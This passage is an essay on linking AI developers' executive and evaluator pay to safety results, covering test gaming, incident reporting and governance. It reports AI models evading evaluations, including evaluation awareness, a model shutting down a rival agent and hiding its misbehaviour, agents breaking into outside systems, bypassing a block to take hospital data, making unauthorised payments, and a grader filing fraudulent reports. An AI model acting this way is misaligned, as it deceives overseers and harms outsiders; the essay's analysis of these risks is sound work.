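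Filtering could also lower the commercial score, because some customers want hacking skills for defence. Moonshot itself says open-weight models can help organisations secure their software. Suppose filtering reduces revenue by 1%, and the revenue score falls steadily from 100% at target to zero at 6% below it. Revenue has a weight of 50% in the product lead's scorecard, so $30,000 of the target bonus depends on it. The lead would lose a sixth of that, or $5,000, for making the model safer. The board could add the lost sales back before calculating the score, much as companies adjust their profits, but it would have to agree on the estimate in advance so that staff couldn't blame any disappointing year on safety.

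A revenue target would also penalise people for delaying a release for safety reasons, unless it was adjusted for the delay. Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards, and that it probably lost much of its lead over competitors as a result.

### How can staff and models game a test?

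The product lead's team can train a model on questions like those in a test. This may make the model safer in general or only teach it to pass the test. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that training can accidentally make misbehaviour harder to detect without removing it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of the training methods behind ChatGPT, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

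Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations, and a test covers four-fifths of the kinds of misbehaviour, so it detects 8%. After more training, the test detects only 0.8%. The team would get the same bonus whether the training worked equally well on everything, which would make the true rate 1%, or merely moved the misbehaviour to situations outside the test, which could leave the true rate close to 10%.

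Staff can also choose test settings that raise the score. Anthropic notes in its advice that results can change with the order of the answer options, or with whether a question is multiple-choice. If such choices typically move a score three points up or down, a team that tries ten settings and reports the best result can expect to raise its score by about 4.6 points without changing the model.

A company can influence its results even more by choosing the benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a set of questions in which the context makes the right answer clear. This set was designed as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that reveal bias. Scores on it have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and other developers reported them as a safety result.

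#### Models that detect tests

A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness. In its March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that this may have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, which had missed some misbehaviour. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) still accepted that the overall risk was very low. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

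If a model misbehaves at a rate m, but never when it detects a test, and it detects a share d of the tests, then

measured rate = (1 − d) × m.

A model that misbehaves 10% of the time in real use, but never when it detects a test, has a measured rate of 8% if it detects 20% of tests and 2% if it detects 80%. More capable models are probably better at detecting tests, so the score could improve with capability while behaviour in real use stays the same. Threatening to cancel bonuses for cheating wouldn't help, because the staff may have done nothing wrong.

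Models can also evade tests more deliberately. In a controlled experiment, several AI agents shared a workspace and competed for resources. Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent and hid its own bad behaviour from the evaluation, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese trade press article.

A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A test score may therefore be too high or too low, so a board can't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount.

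### Which test results could pay depend on?

Tests that outsiders run and keep secret are harder to game. Staff can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, and outsiders choose the test settings. A company could still publish its own benchmark results but tie pay only to the hidden test. If a model scores 95% on the public questions and 70% on hidden ones of similar difficulty, the team has probably trained it towards the public test.

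Developers already give outsiders some access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Outside testing can also be fast. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, and the British and American institutes described preliminary findings while the weights were still unpublished.

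If pay depends on outside evaluators' findings, the terms on which they work matter. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing. For a November review, METR had much more access and the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had removed. If executives could lose pay over a result, their company should have no veto over it. Keeping a test secret doesn't solve evaluation awareness, because a model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test.

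#### Paying people to find failures

A company could also pay testers for each serious failure they find before release. This would reward searching for failures, which a bonus for good scores discourages, and other people could check a reported failure by reproducing it. Outside scrutiny can also lead to a more thorough search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins and found three cases. It found the fourth only while preparing files for METR, when it discovered a set of transcripts it had overlooked.

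The payment for finding a failure should depend on its severity, or testers will report many trivial ones. It should go to people who didn't build the model, since a builder could plant a flaw and collect the reward for finding it. The product lead's bonus shouldn't fall when testers find a failure before release, because that would give the lead a reason to obstruct them. The bonus could fall if the team launches the model without fixing the failure.

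Finding few failures could still mean that the testers were careless. A board can check this by using two teams that work separately and comparing what they find:

estimated total = failures found by team A × failures found by team B ÷ failures found by both.

If one team finds 20 failures in a model, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It underestimates the total if both teams tend to miss the same kinds of failure, which may well happen if the model hides some of them.

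#### Pass marks

Rewards can depend on a pass mark, such as testers getting a model to help with a cyberattack in fewer than 1% of attempts. The mark should apply to the safeguards of any model capable of serious harm, so that a company isn't rewarded merely for having a weak model.

It also has to specify the number of attempts. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no success in n independent attempts would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only at 299 attempts. A team that stopped after 50 failed attempts could rule out only rates of about 6% or higher. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so 299 attempts with the same method would be weaker evidence than the formula implies.

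The board should set the threshold for a test before training begins, while nobody knows the result. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Both updates may be justified, since a company learns more about a danger over time. But a threshold that staff can change after seeing a result is a weak basis for pay.

Someone independent also has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Executives would have had a personal stake in that judgment if their bonuses had depended on the models staying below the threshold.

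The rule must also cover missing results. *The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 METR tried to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself, but was unable to. If a missing result counted as a pass, a product lead whose model nobody could test properly would earn the full safety bonus. The company could instead hold back the $12,000 until the testers have a usable result, and cancel it if the lead releases the model without one.

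## Can incidents and other deployment records be used to reward safety?

Tests only approximate how a model behaves in real use, so a board might prefer to base pay on records of what happened after release. AI developers already keep many commercial records of this kind, such as the number of users, revenue, launch dates and the number of releases. On their own, these are poor measures of safety because most of them improve as the company exposes more people to its models.

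Suppose the product lead's model causes two serious incidents per million hours of use, and customers use it for 10 million hours in a year. The next year the lead's team halves the incident rate while use triples. Since

incidents = hours of use × incidents per hour,

the total rises from 20 to 30. A bonus for usage would pay for the tripling even if the model had not become any safer. A bonus for few incidents would punish the lead, although each hour of use is now half as dangerous.

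Dividing incidents by use gives a fairer measure of the lead's work, but the public is affected by the total number of incidents, which rose by half. Executives decide how widely to deploy a model, so their pay should reflect total harm as well as the incident rate.

Staff can also lower the rate by adding harmless use. If the company gives away another 30 million hours of simple translation that causes no incidents, the rate halves again even though nobody is safer. The rate should therefore cover only one kind of work, such as the hours AI agents spend with access to customers' systems.

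A company can attach a condition to a bonus for launching on time, such as paying it only if the testers finished before the launch. The deadline should then move when the testers need more time. Even with a condition, the number of releases is of little use as a basis for bonuses, because a team can split one release into three.

### When low counts earn money

Dividing incident counts by use doesn't solve their worst problem, which is that people can improve them by not reporting incidents. American factories have long had this problem. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, distinguishes two kinds of bonus programme. Rate-based programmes reward workers for low numbers of reported injuries, while behaviour-based programmes reward actions such as suggesting a safety improvement. An estimated 22% of US manufacturers had rate-based programmes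 in 2010, and nearly three-quarters of those rewarded workers for having no reported injuries or illnesses.

One example in the review is a $100 bonus for a year without reported injuries. If each member of a 50-person team gets this bonus only when nobody reports an injury, a worker who reports a sprained wrist costs the team $5,000. The worker loses only $100 of that, but has to face 49 colleagues who lost their bonuses too. Several experts told GAO that such peer pressure makes under-reporting more likely. They also worried about offering large rewards when injuries are minor and easy to hide.

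There is less research on this than these warnings suggest. Of the 26 studies in the review, six evaluated incentive programmes. Only two of those examined the effect on reporting, and neither found one. One asked nurses in two states how often people reported injuries at their workplaces, so it measured their impressions. The other looked only at behaviour-based programmes.

Three more studies found fewer injuries under incentive programmes, but a company's records would show the same fall if workers simply reported fewer of their injuries. Researchers usually can't see workers' medical files, so they can't identify people who were hurt and didn't report it. The review's best evidence of underreporting concerns drug testing rather than bonuses. At a large retail chain, testing employees after accidents seems to have discouraged them from reporting minor injuries.

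The danger is therefore plausible but poorly measured. I still expect it to be worse at an AI developer than in a factory, because an engineer can leave a problem in a log file unreported, while an injured worker may need a doctor.

Customers can create the same pressure as a bonus does. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38% of those whose clients had asked for their injury rates before signing had rate-based programmes, compared with 13% of the others. Business customers who choose an AI developer by its incident count may encourage it to find fewer incidents.

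In 2012 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, recommended modest rewards, such as T-shirts for members of safety committees, for spotting hazards or helping to investigate accidents and near misses, according to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012). A 2016 OSHA rule forbids employers to punish workers for reporting injuries. An October 2018 OSHA memo still allows bonuses for low injury rates if the employer takes adequate precautions to keep people willing to report, such as also rewarding workers for identifying hazards.

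### Texas City

Even an accurate injury count can fail to reflect the most serious danger. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). A drum had overfilled, and flammable liquid shot out of its stack. All 15 died in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the drum.

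According to GAO, the refinery tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness. The Board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said that BP judged its safety record by the number of individual injuries from things like slips, falls and vehicle accidents (Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). Workers could have prevented all of those injuries without making the drum safer. The Board blamed cost-cutting, pressure to produce and a failure to invest, and concluded that the low injury rate had given a false picture of the danger of a major accident.

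OSHA, the regulator, also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. It made only one planned inspection of Texas City's process safety, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005. A separate panel found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. Transocean repeated the mistake when it paid safety bonuses based on incident rates for 2010, the year its rig exploded.

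An AI developer could make this mistake by basing safety rewards on counts of offensive answers and botched refunds. Such failures are common enough to count, and staff can reduce them quickly. But their number may have little to do with whether an agent can get around the controls on a hospital's computer system.

### What do AI developers' incident reports count?

OpenAI set up a public page for cases of misbehaving agents after some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. By mid-October the page listed 19 cases, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, a model got around a block and downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website. In another, a model made an unauthorised payment with somebody else's cryptocurrency to finish a task.

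Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, but OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. OpenAI did not learn of three of the four newest cases, all from June, until August or September. If it had paid a bonus at the end of June for having few known incidents in the previous six months, those three would not have counted.

The number a company reports depends on how hard it looks:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share reported.

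A company with fewer incidents can report more of them if it detects a larger share. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents and notices 20% of them, while a rival has 50 and notices 80%. If both report everything they notice, the first reports 20 incidents and the rival 40, so the safer company looks twice as bad. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so its count could rise even if its models behave no worse. Anthropic's count of break-ins during hacking tests rose from three to four when the company found transcripts it had overlooked.

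Public lists have the same bias. An AI agent searched public documents for METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and found 24 incidents with enough detail to include. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. If companies were ranked by their number of incidents on this list, Anthropic would look seven times as dangerous as OpenAI, and companies that publish nothing would look safest.

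Results are easier to compare when one outside organization runs the same test on several companies' models. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute started a hacking evaluation in which models went beyond the permitted scope 19 times. (This total matches OpenAI's list only by coincidence.) OpenAI says two of these events involved one of its models and the other 17 involved another lab's. To compare the labs, these counts still need to be divided by the number of attempts each lab's models made.

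Companies can also decide what counts as an incident. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew about it but decided not to disclose it, according to a Reuters investigation described in Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said it had considered the case similar to others it had already shared (Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). That may have been an honest judgement, but if bonuses had depended on it, the people making it would have had a financial stake in it.

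OpenAI warns that its reports don't show how often misbehaviour occurs. No US law required it to disclose such incidents, while the EU gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report serious ones and two days for the most severe, according to Fortune (2026). A legal definition gives a board a firmer basis for pay than one written by its own managers, but it still covers only the incidents that somebody notices.

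Developers can't safely rely on another model to count incidents either. In OpenAI's most recent case, from 6 October, a model the company used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

The causes of incidents suggest better things to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic attributed much of the trouble with their AI agents to small operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and to very hard or impossible tasks that led agents to cheat (IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). Staff can check access settings before every test, and a company can record whether they did.

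### Which other records could pay depend on?

#### Severity and use

A board could weight incidents by severity and divide by use:

severity rate = (minor + 10 × serious + 100 × critical) ÷ millions of hours of use.

If minor, serious and critical incidents are weighted 1, 10 and 100, then 30 minor incidents, four serious ones and one critical one in 10 million hours give a weighted rate of 17 per million hours. This is better than a plain count, which would treat the critical incident the same as a minor one. But if a manager reclassifies the critical incident as serious, the rate falls to 8 without any improvement in safety. Someone who has no stake in the bonus and can see the full logs should therefore grade the incidents. METR found grading difficult because companies often publish very little about each case.

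Incident counts also depend a lot on luck. A company that averages one critical incident a year still has a 37% chance of none in a given year and a 26% chance of two or more. An average over several years would be steadier, and the measure should have a small weight.

#### Time to find and fix a problem

Staff have much more control over how quickly they fix a problem, and a score for fixing it on time doesn't fall just because someone reported it. But average fix times can mislead if they leave out open cases. Suppose a team fixes nine problems in five days each and leaves a tenth open for 200 days. The average is five days if the company counts only closed cases, but 24.5 days if it includes the open one.

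The company also has to decide whether to start the clock at the incident or at its discovery. The unauthorised cryptocurrency payment took place on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September, at least 67 days later. Starting the clock at discovery leaves out this delay. But if the clock starts at the incident, anyone who searches old logs risks finding one that makes the team's average much worse.

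One solution is to plant harmless fake incidents in the logs and see how many the team finds. If it finds 8 of 20, it notices roughly 40% of incidents. If it also found 30 real ones, the true number is probably about 75, provided the fakes are as hard to spot as real incidents. If the team is scored on the share of fakes it finds, it earns more by looking harder, and finding a real incident doesn't reduce its score.

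"Fixed" also needs a definition. A team could close a case with a narrow fix, such as blocking the one website an agent misused, or with a broader one, such as cutting models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, as OpenAI says it did. People outside the team should try to reproduce the original failure, and variations on it, before the case is counted as fixed.

#### Reports from staff

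*OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure framework lets any employee flag a case of misalignment. A developer could also pay people for reports, but paying for each one would attract many trivial ones. Nor can a board set a sensible target for the number of reports, since a rise may reflect more danger or more honest reporting.

Small rewards for reports that lead to a change make more sense, similar to OSHA's T-shirts. The company can also score managers on how quickly they answer reports. GAO's findings give this approach some support. Three of the four studies that examined safety culture found that a good one, which includes open communication about hazards, made people more likely to report injuries or accidents.

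#### Evaluations and overdue work

The percentage of evaluations that a team finishes before release has the same flaw as the lead's count of finished reviews, because an unfinished one may matter most. Finishing the required evaluations therefore works better as a gate than as a scored percentage.

Overdue safety work suits a scorecard better. It covers repairs and missing safeguards that staff have agreed to complete or add but haven't. A growing backlog of this work would have been a useful warning at a refinery that was cutting costs. The company could count the share of tasks past their due date, giving more weight to urgent ones. It should use the original due date, because managers could otherwise clear any backlog by extending deadlines. Auditors should also be able to add tasks, because the team could otherwise keep work from counting as late by never recording it.

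#### Audit findings

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that six AI and chip companies promised the White House in September 2026 that independent auditors would assess the controls on their models. A bonus for few audit findings would give executives a reason to hire a lenient auditor. They would have less reason to do so if the bonus rewarded findings that the company resolved and was reduced for ones that returned the following year. In any case, a board committee should choose the auditor.

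### Paying for computing power

A company can also measure what it puts into safety, such as the share of its computing power that goes to safety research. Researchers can't run large experiments without this power, and the same chips could serve customers or train stronger models, so using them for safety research has a commercial cost.

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to Superalignment, a new team that was to work out how to control AI systems smarter than humans. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), Kahn cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that it never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1%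 to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

The wording would have been too vague to base pay on, even if OpenAI was sincere. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, executives could have collected bonuses for the first three years while providing almost nothing.

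The pledge also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, it grows 256-fold in four years. A fifth of the original amount would then be less than 0.1% of the total.

The share of computing power spent on safety is just as hard to define. In the starting case of Gan's economic model, an AI lab gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety's share is 5% of the total, but about 9% of the computing power used for research. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, but this relied on best-effort labels for a single week. The company treats its computing power as one pool and doesn't assess it by workload, so an auditor would have trouble checking a bonus based on safety's share.

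More computing power doesn't buy safety knowledge in proportion. Gan assumes that half of the lab's learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%).

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% raises the speed by 21%, and quadrupling the share to 20% raises the speed by 50%. If the assumption is even roughly right, a bonus that rose in proportion to the share would overstate the benefit.

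The timing of safety research also affects risk in the model, which starts from a scenario in which a lab at full speed has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI. Gan takes that figure from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and doesn't present it as an estimate. Giving safety research a constant 14.8% of computing power, which reduces service to customers, lowers the chance to 57.7%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it further, to 51.0%, for the same loss of service, because early knowledge reduces all the later risk.

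The best schedule of this kind starts by devoting more than a third of computing power to safety research, then cuts that share in stages. A lab that followed this schedule would lose points on a scorecard that required the share to rise every year.

The label "safety research" is the weakest point because staff can apply it to work that mainly makes models more capable. Some legitimate safety research also improves capability. In Gan's tests, a regulator who fixes the shares in advance gains more from knowing whether safety work also advances capability than from knowing whether it is unusually unproductive.

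I'd therefore make the share a minimum condition for executives' bonuses, fix its definition in advance, and pay nothing extra for exceeding it. Such a condition would have been enough to expose a gap between 20% and 2%.

### Lessons from self-driving cars

As a simple deployment measure, California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements, the occasions when the self-driving system failed or the human driver had to take over for safety. Together with the miles driven, these reports gave the state and the public a rough indication of how well the technology worked.

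A company could increase the average distance a self-driving car travels between human takeovers without improving the car, by driving it less in cities. Suppose the car needs a takeover every 500 miles in a city and every 5,000 miles on a motorway. Over 10,000 miles, it averages one takeover per 909 miles if half the driving is in the city, and one per 2,632 miles if only a tenth is.

Tying bonuses to how rarely test drivers take over from a self-driving car would be dangerous, since a takeover is a precaution. A driver who might lose a bonus could wait too long before grabbing the wheel. AI developers would create the same problem if they rewarded teams for how rarely a person has to interrupt an agent. Staff should feel free to stop an agent when they aren't sure what it is doing.

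The measure also means little for a car with no driver on board. In April 2026 California adopted its most significant changes to the rules since it first allowed driverless testing in 2018, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking as well as collisions (CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*). The rules also set stricter requirements for a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicles are safe enough (Covington, 2026).

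Several measures are harder to game than one, but each can still be ambiguous. A car may rarely brake hard because it drives cautiously or because it brakes too late. California can respond to bad figures by limiting a company's fleet size, its speed or the weather it operates in, which suits ambiguous data better than an automatic payment would. An AI developer's board could likewise restrict a model's use while it investigates ambiguous records.

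### A sample scorecard

The product lead's target bonus includes $12,000 for safety. A board could replace the count of finished reviews with the five measures below. The required evaluations have no weight in the table because the whole bonus would still depend on finishing them before release. The last column gives invented results for one year.

| Measure | Kind | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
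| Planted incidents that the team finds within two weeks | Leading | 30% | 80% |
| Serious problems fixed by their deadline, counting open cases | Leading | 25% | 90% |
| Safety work past its original due date | Leading | 20% | 50% |
| Audit findings that return after a supposed fix | Leading | 10% | 100% |
| Severity rate for harm to outsiders, averaged over three years | Lagging | 15% | 60% |

The weighted score is

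30% × 80% + 25% × 90% + 20% × 50% + 10% × 100% + 15% × 60% = 75.5%,

and the lead receives $9,060.

Planted incidents have the largest weight because the other measures depend on people noticing problems. Many of them should imitate severe failures, such as an agent getting around access controls. Otherwise a team could score well by catching only minor failures.

Deadlines for fixes should depend on severity, and someone outside the team should set them. Overdue fixes have a fairly high weight because a team under pressure to launch will be tempted to postpone fixes. Recurring audit findings have a low weight because a team may have only a handful in a year, and one could swing the score.

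The scorecard includes the lagging measure because a team could do well on every precaution and still release a harmful model. The measure covers only harm to outsiders, so staff lose no pay when they catch a problem inside the company. Its weight is small because luck affects it so much. Since incidents can take months to surface, the company should hold back the pay tied to this measure ($1,800 at target) for at least a year.

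The weights also have to let the lead earn more by uncovering harm than by missing it. Suppose better monitoring raises the score for planted incidents from 40% to 80%, but also uncovers harm that lowers the lagging score from 100% to 60%. The lead gains $1,440 from the first change and loses $720 from the second, a net gain of $720. If the two weights were swapped, better monitoring would leave the lead $720 worse off.

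The number of reports from staff isn't on the scorecard, but the board should still see it every month and ask questions if it suddenly drops.

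## How should the people who judge safety be paid?

The product lead's scorecard relies on people outside the team to grade incidents, set deadlines and decide whether a fix works. Other specialists test each model before release, and their findings can delay a launch. If these risk evaluators own shares in the company, an honest warning can cost them money.

In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, Scholl argued that by 2024 nearly all staff at AI companies already received a substantial part of their pay in shares, including those who decided whether a new model was safe to build and release. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its governance could lead to decisions that "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. An employee paid in shares who recommends such a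 decision could lose money along with the investors.

### What can a warning cost?

Suppose an evaluator holds $1 million in shares and tells the board that a model isn't ready. The company delays the launch and the share price falls by 10%. The evaluator loses $100,000, or four months' pay on a salary of $300,000.

Shares also give the evaluator something to lose from an accident, so they don't always favour a launch. Suppose the model has a probability q of causing an accident that halves the share price. Launching then costs the evaluator q × $500,000 on average, while a delay costs $100,000 for certain. For someone who thinks only of the money, a delay is worthwhile when

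q × $500,000 is greater than $100,000,

which means when q is above 20%. Few outsiders would accept a one-in-five chance of a serious accident, or even one in fifty. The size of the holding doesn't change the 20%, because both losses grow with it, but a larger holding makes the temptation stronger. An evaluator with no shares loses nothing either way and can apply whatever limit the company's safety framework sets.

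A 10% fall would be large for one delay, and the evaluator might lose nothing if the price recovered before they sold. But many employees have far more than $1 million at stake. Anthropic's stock expense still to be recorded averages roughly $4.5 million per employee, and a 10% fall on that amount would cost $450,000.

### Cash instead of shares

Scholl proposes paying risk evaluators in cash. One commenter on the essay estimated that the large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing the equity of 1,000 such employees would cost around $600 million a year. But only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks, as another commenter replied, and for 100 people the cost would be about $60 million a year. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz,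 2026). A leading developer can afford to pay its evaluators in cash, though a start-up might not be able to.

Evaluators may be harder to persuade than the finance department to accept cash instead of shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading at about $97.17. That was five and a half times the price of the options the company granted in February. Someone who took $1 million in cash in February instead of shares at that price would have missed a gain of about $4.5 million. The shares could have fallen instead, and a company can pay extra cash to make up for the lost chance of a gain. Still, good evaluators who watch their colleagues get rich may move to model development or to a rival.

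The company also has to decide who counts as an evaluator. Commenters named company leaders, safety staff and "red-teamers", who attack a model to find its weaknesses. A clear boundary makes it harder to move between jobs, because each move changes how a person is paid. It also works less well for a researcher who evaluates models for six months and then returns to building them, since that researcher will soon earn shares again.

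#### Would cash weaken the warning?

Some objections to paying safety evaluators differently from other staff concern how colleagues would react. An evaluator who says "stop" despite owning $1 million in shares is more convincing, because stopping could lower the value of those shares. Colleagues might also see a separately paid group as outsiders rather than part of the team, and resist its decisions.

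One reply in the discussion was that a company should act on the evidence, under rules it has set in advance, and not on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much money the warning cost them. The commenter who had raised the objections agreed, but didn't expect companies to work that well and still favoured cash. The argument about warnings that cost the evaluator money also has a gap, because colleagues see only the warnings that people give, not the ones that evaluators with a lot of shares kept to themselves.

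A harder objection to answer is that evaluators may already speak up and executives ignore them, in which case changing evaluators' pay would achieve little. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had lost its confidence. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return. Altman was back after five days, and two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned.

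That dispute wasn't about a failed safety test, and many employees may have supported Altman for reasons other than money. But it suggests that people without a financial stake can't easily enforce a decision that costs everyone else a lot of money. Cash pay therefore works best with a rule that evaluators must approve a model before the company can launch it.

#### Other ways to pay evaluators

One commenter would go further and remove profit-based equity from all technical and policy staff, although this might be too expensive. The same person suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. That would reward the right result, but someone would have to decide when it had happened, perhaps decades later.

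Another suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then give them a huge prize. Only people with other income could afford to take the job. More seriously, a warning that stops a dangerous model also prevents the harm that would have proved the evaluator right.

#### Shares from earlier years

Switching an evaluator's pay to cash doesn't change the shares they already own. If the evaluator with $1 million in shares starts earning a cash salary tomorrow, a 10% fall in the share price would still cost them $100,000. Selling the shares would take time because Anthropic limits sales after the listing. If the price held steady and the evaluator sold as much as allowed, they would still have $550,000 at risk after the second round of sales.

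The company could instead exchange a new evaluator's shares for a fixed cash sum. It should base the sum on a price from before the appointment, such as the average over the previous three months, and make the exchange compulsory. Otherwise an evaluator who had just seen an alarming test result could ask for the cash before other shareholders heard about it.

Promising the shares to charity helps less. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, but a donor may still want the charity to receive as much as possible. This matters because some of the people who judge risk are founders, and no salary arrangement can make Dario Amodei indifferent to Anthropic's share price. The most a company can do in such cases is give someone else the power to stop a launch too.

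### How financial firms pay their risk staff

Financial firms have a similar problem, because a risk officer who limits a trader's positions may reduce the firm's profits. The FCA's *SYSC 19G MIFIDPRU Remuneration Code* requires British investment firms to give staff in control functions, such as risk management and compliance, appropriate authority and independence from the business they oversee. Firms must pay these staff for "the achievement of the objectives linked to their functions", and that pay must be "independent of the performance of the business areas they control". Banks follow a similar rule.

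Even the smallest investment firms must follow this rule, although the code exempts them from many others. The board or its pay committee must directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers, so that the managers these officers check can't use bonuses to punish them. The FCA also considers it usually appropriate to give control staff less variable pay, relative to their salary, than the people they check, and accepts that some staff may receive only fixed pay.

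The rule still lets a head of risk earn more when the whole firm does well, and it doesn't require firms to pay risk officers entirely in cash. At all but the smallest firms, the performance pay of staff whose work materially affects risk must depend partly on the firm's overall results. These staff include the managers of control functions and anyone who can veto a new product.

At a large financial firm this may not matter much. If a trading desk earns a tenth of the profits and the head of risk cuts the desk's profits by 10%, the firm's profit falls by 1%. An AI developer may earn most of its revenue from one family of models, so the business area that an evaluator controls is nearly the whole company. Copying the financial rule word for word would leave much of the conflict in place. An AI developer would also have to keep evaluators' pay independent of the company's results and share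 price.

A company would also need to choose objectives for judging evaluators. It could look at whether they finish tests that can support a decision, how many planted failures they find, and whether outsiders who repeat their tests get the same results. These would be better objectives than the number of launches they block, which would reward false alarms.

### Anthropic's trustees and directors

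Anthropic already applies the principle at the top of its structure, to the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Each trustee receives $400,000 a year in cash, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, gets another $25,000, according to Financial Express (2026). Their pay can't depend on Anthropic's profits or on what the company does, and they may not buy or hold its shares, so a trustee who supports a long delay loses no money by it. The trustees also choose their own successors, so company managers can't remove an inconvenient trustee by not reappointing them.

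But the trustees elect directors rather than judge individual models, and Anthropic pays its outside directors partly in shares. Under a policy it adopted in September 2026, each receives $100,000 a year in cash and, from the 2027 annual meeting, stock awards worth $325,000 a year. A committee chair gets another $30,000 in cash. Vas Narasimhan, who chairs the compensation committee, would receive $455,000 a year, 71% of it in shares. The FCA's code forbids investment firms to pay variable remuneration to non-executive directors. Anthropic's awards have a fixed value at the start, so they might not count as variable under that code, but their later value depends on the share price.

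The amounts are modest for people like Narasimhan, who also runs Novartis. A 10% fall in the share price would reduce one year's $325,000 award by $32,500. Still, Anthropic could easily remove the conflict by paying the award in cash.

Narasimhan is also on the safety and risk committee, whose other member is Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Because Narasimhan serves on both committees, what he learns about a missed test can influence executives' pay without passing through management. But this also gives one part-time director a lot of responsibility. If he accepts a weak explanation on the safety committee, he is unlikely to question it when he sets the bonuses.

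The trust's control of the board is less secure than its trustees' pay suggests. In early October 2026 it had filled only three of its four seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026). The other three directors included Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the chief executive could break a tie. KSL reports that Anthropic is also using an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and corporate governance committee. The trustees' independence protects the public only as far as it affects the directors and executives who make the decisions.

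### What does the EU expect?

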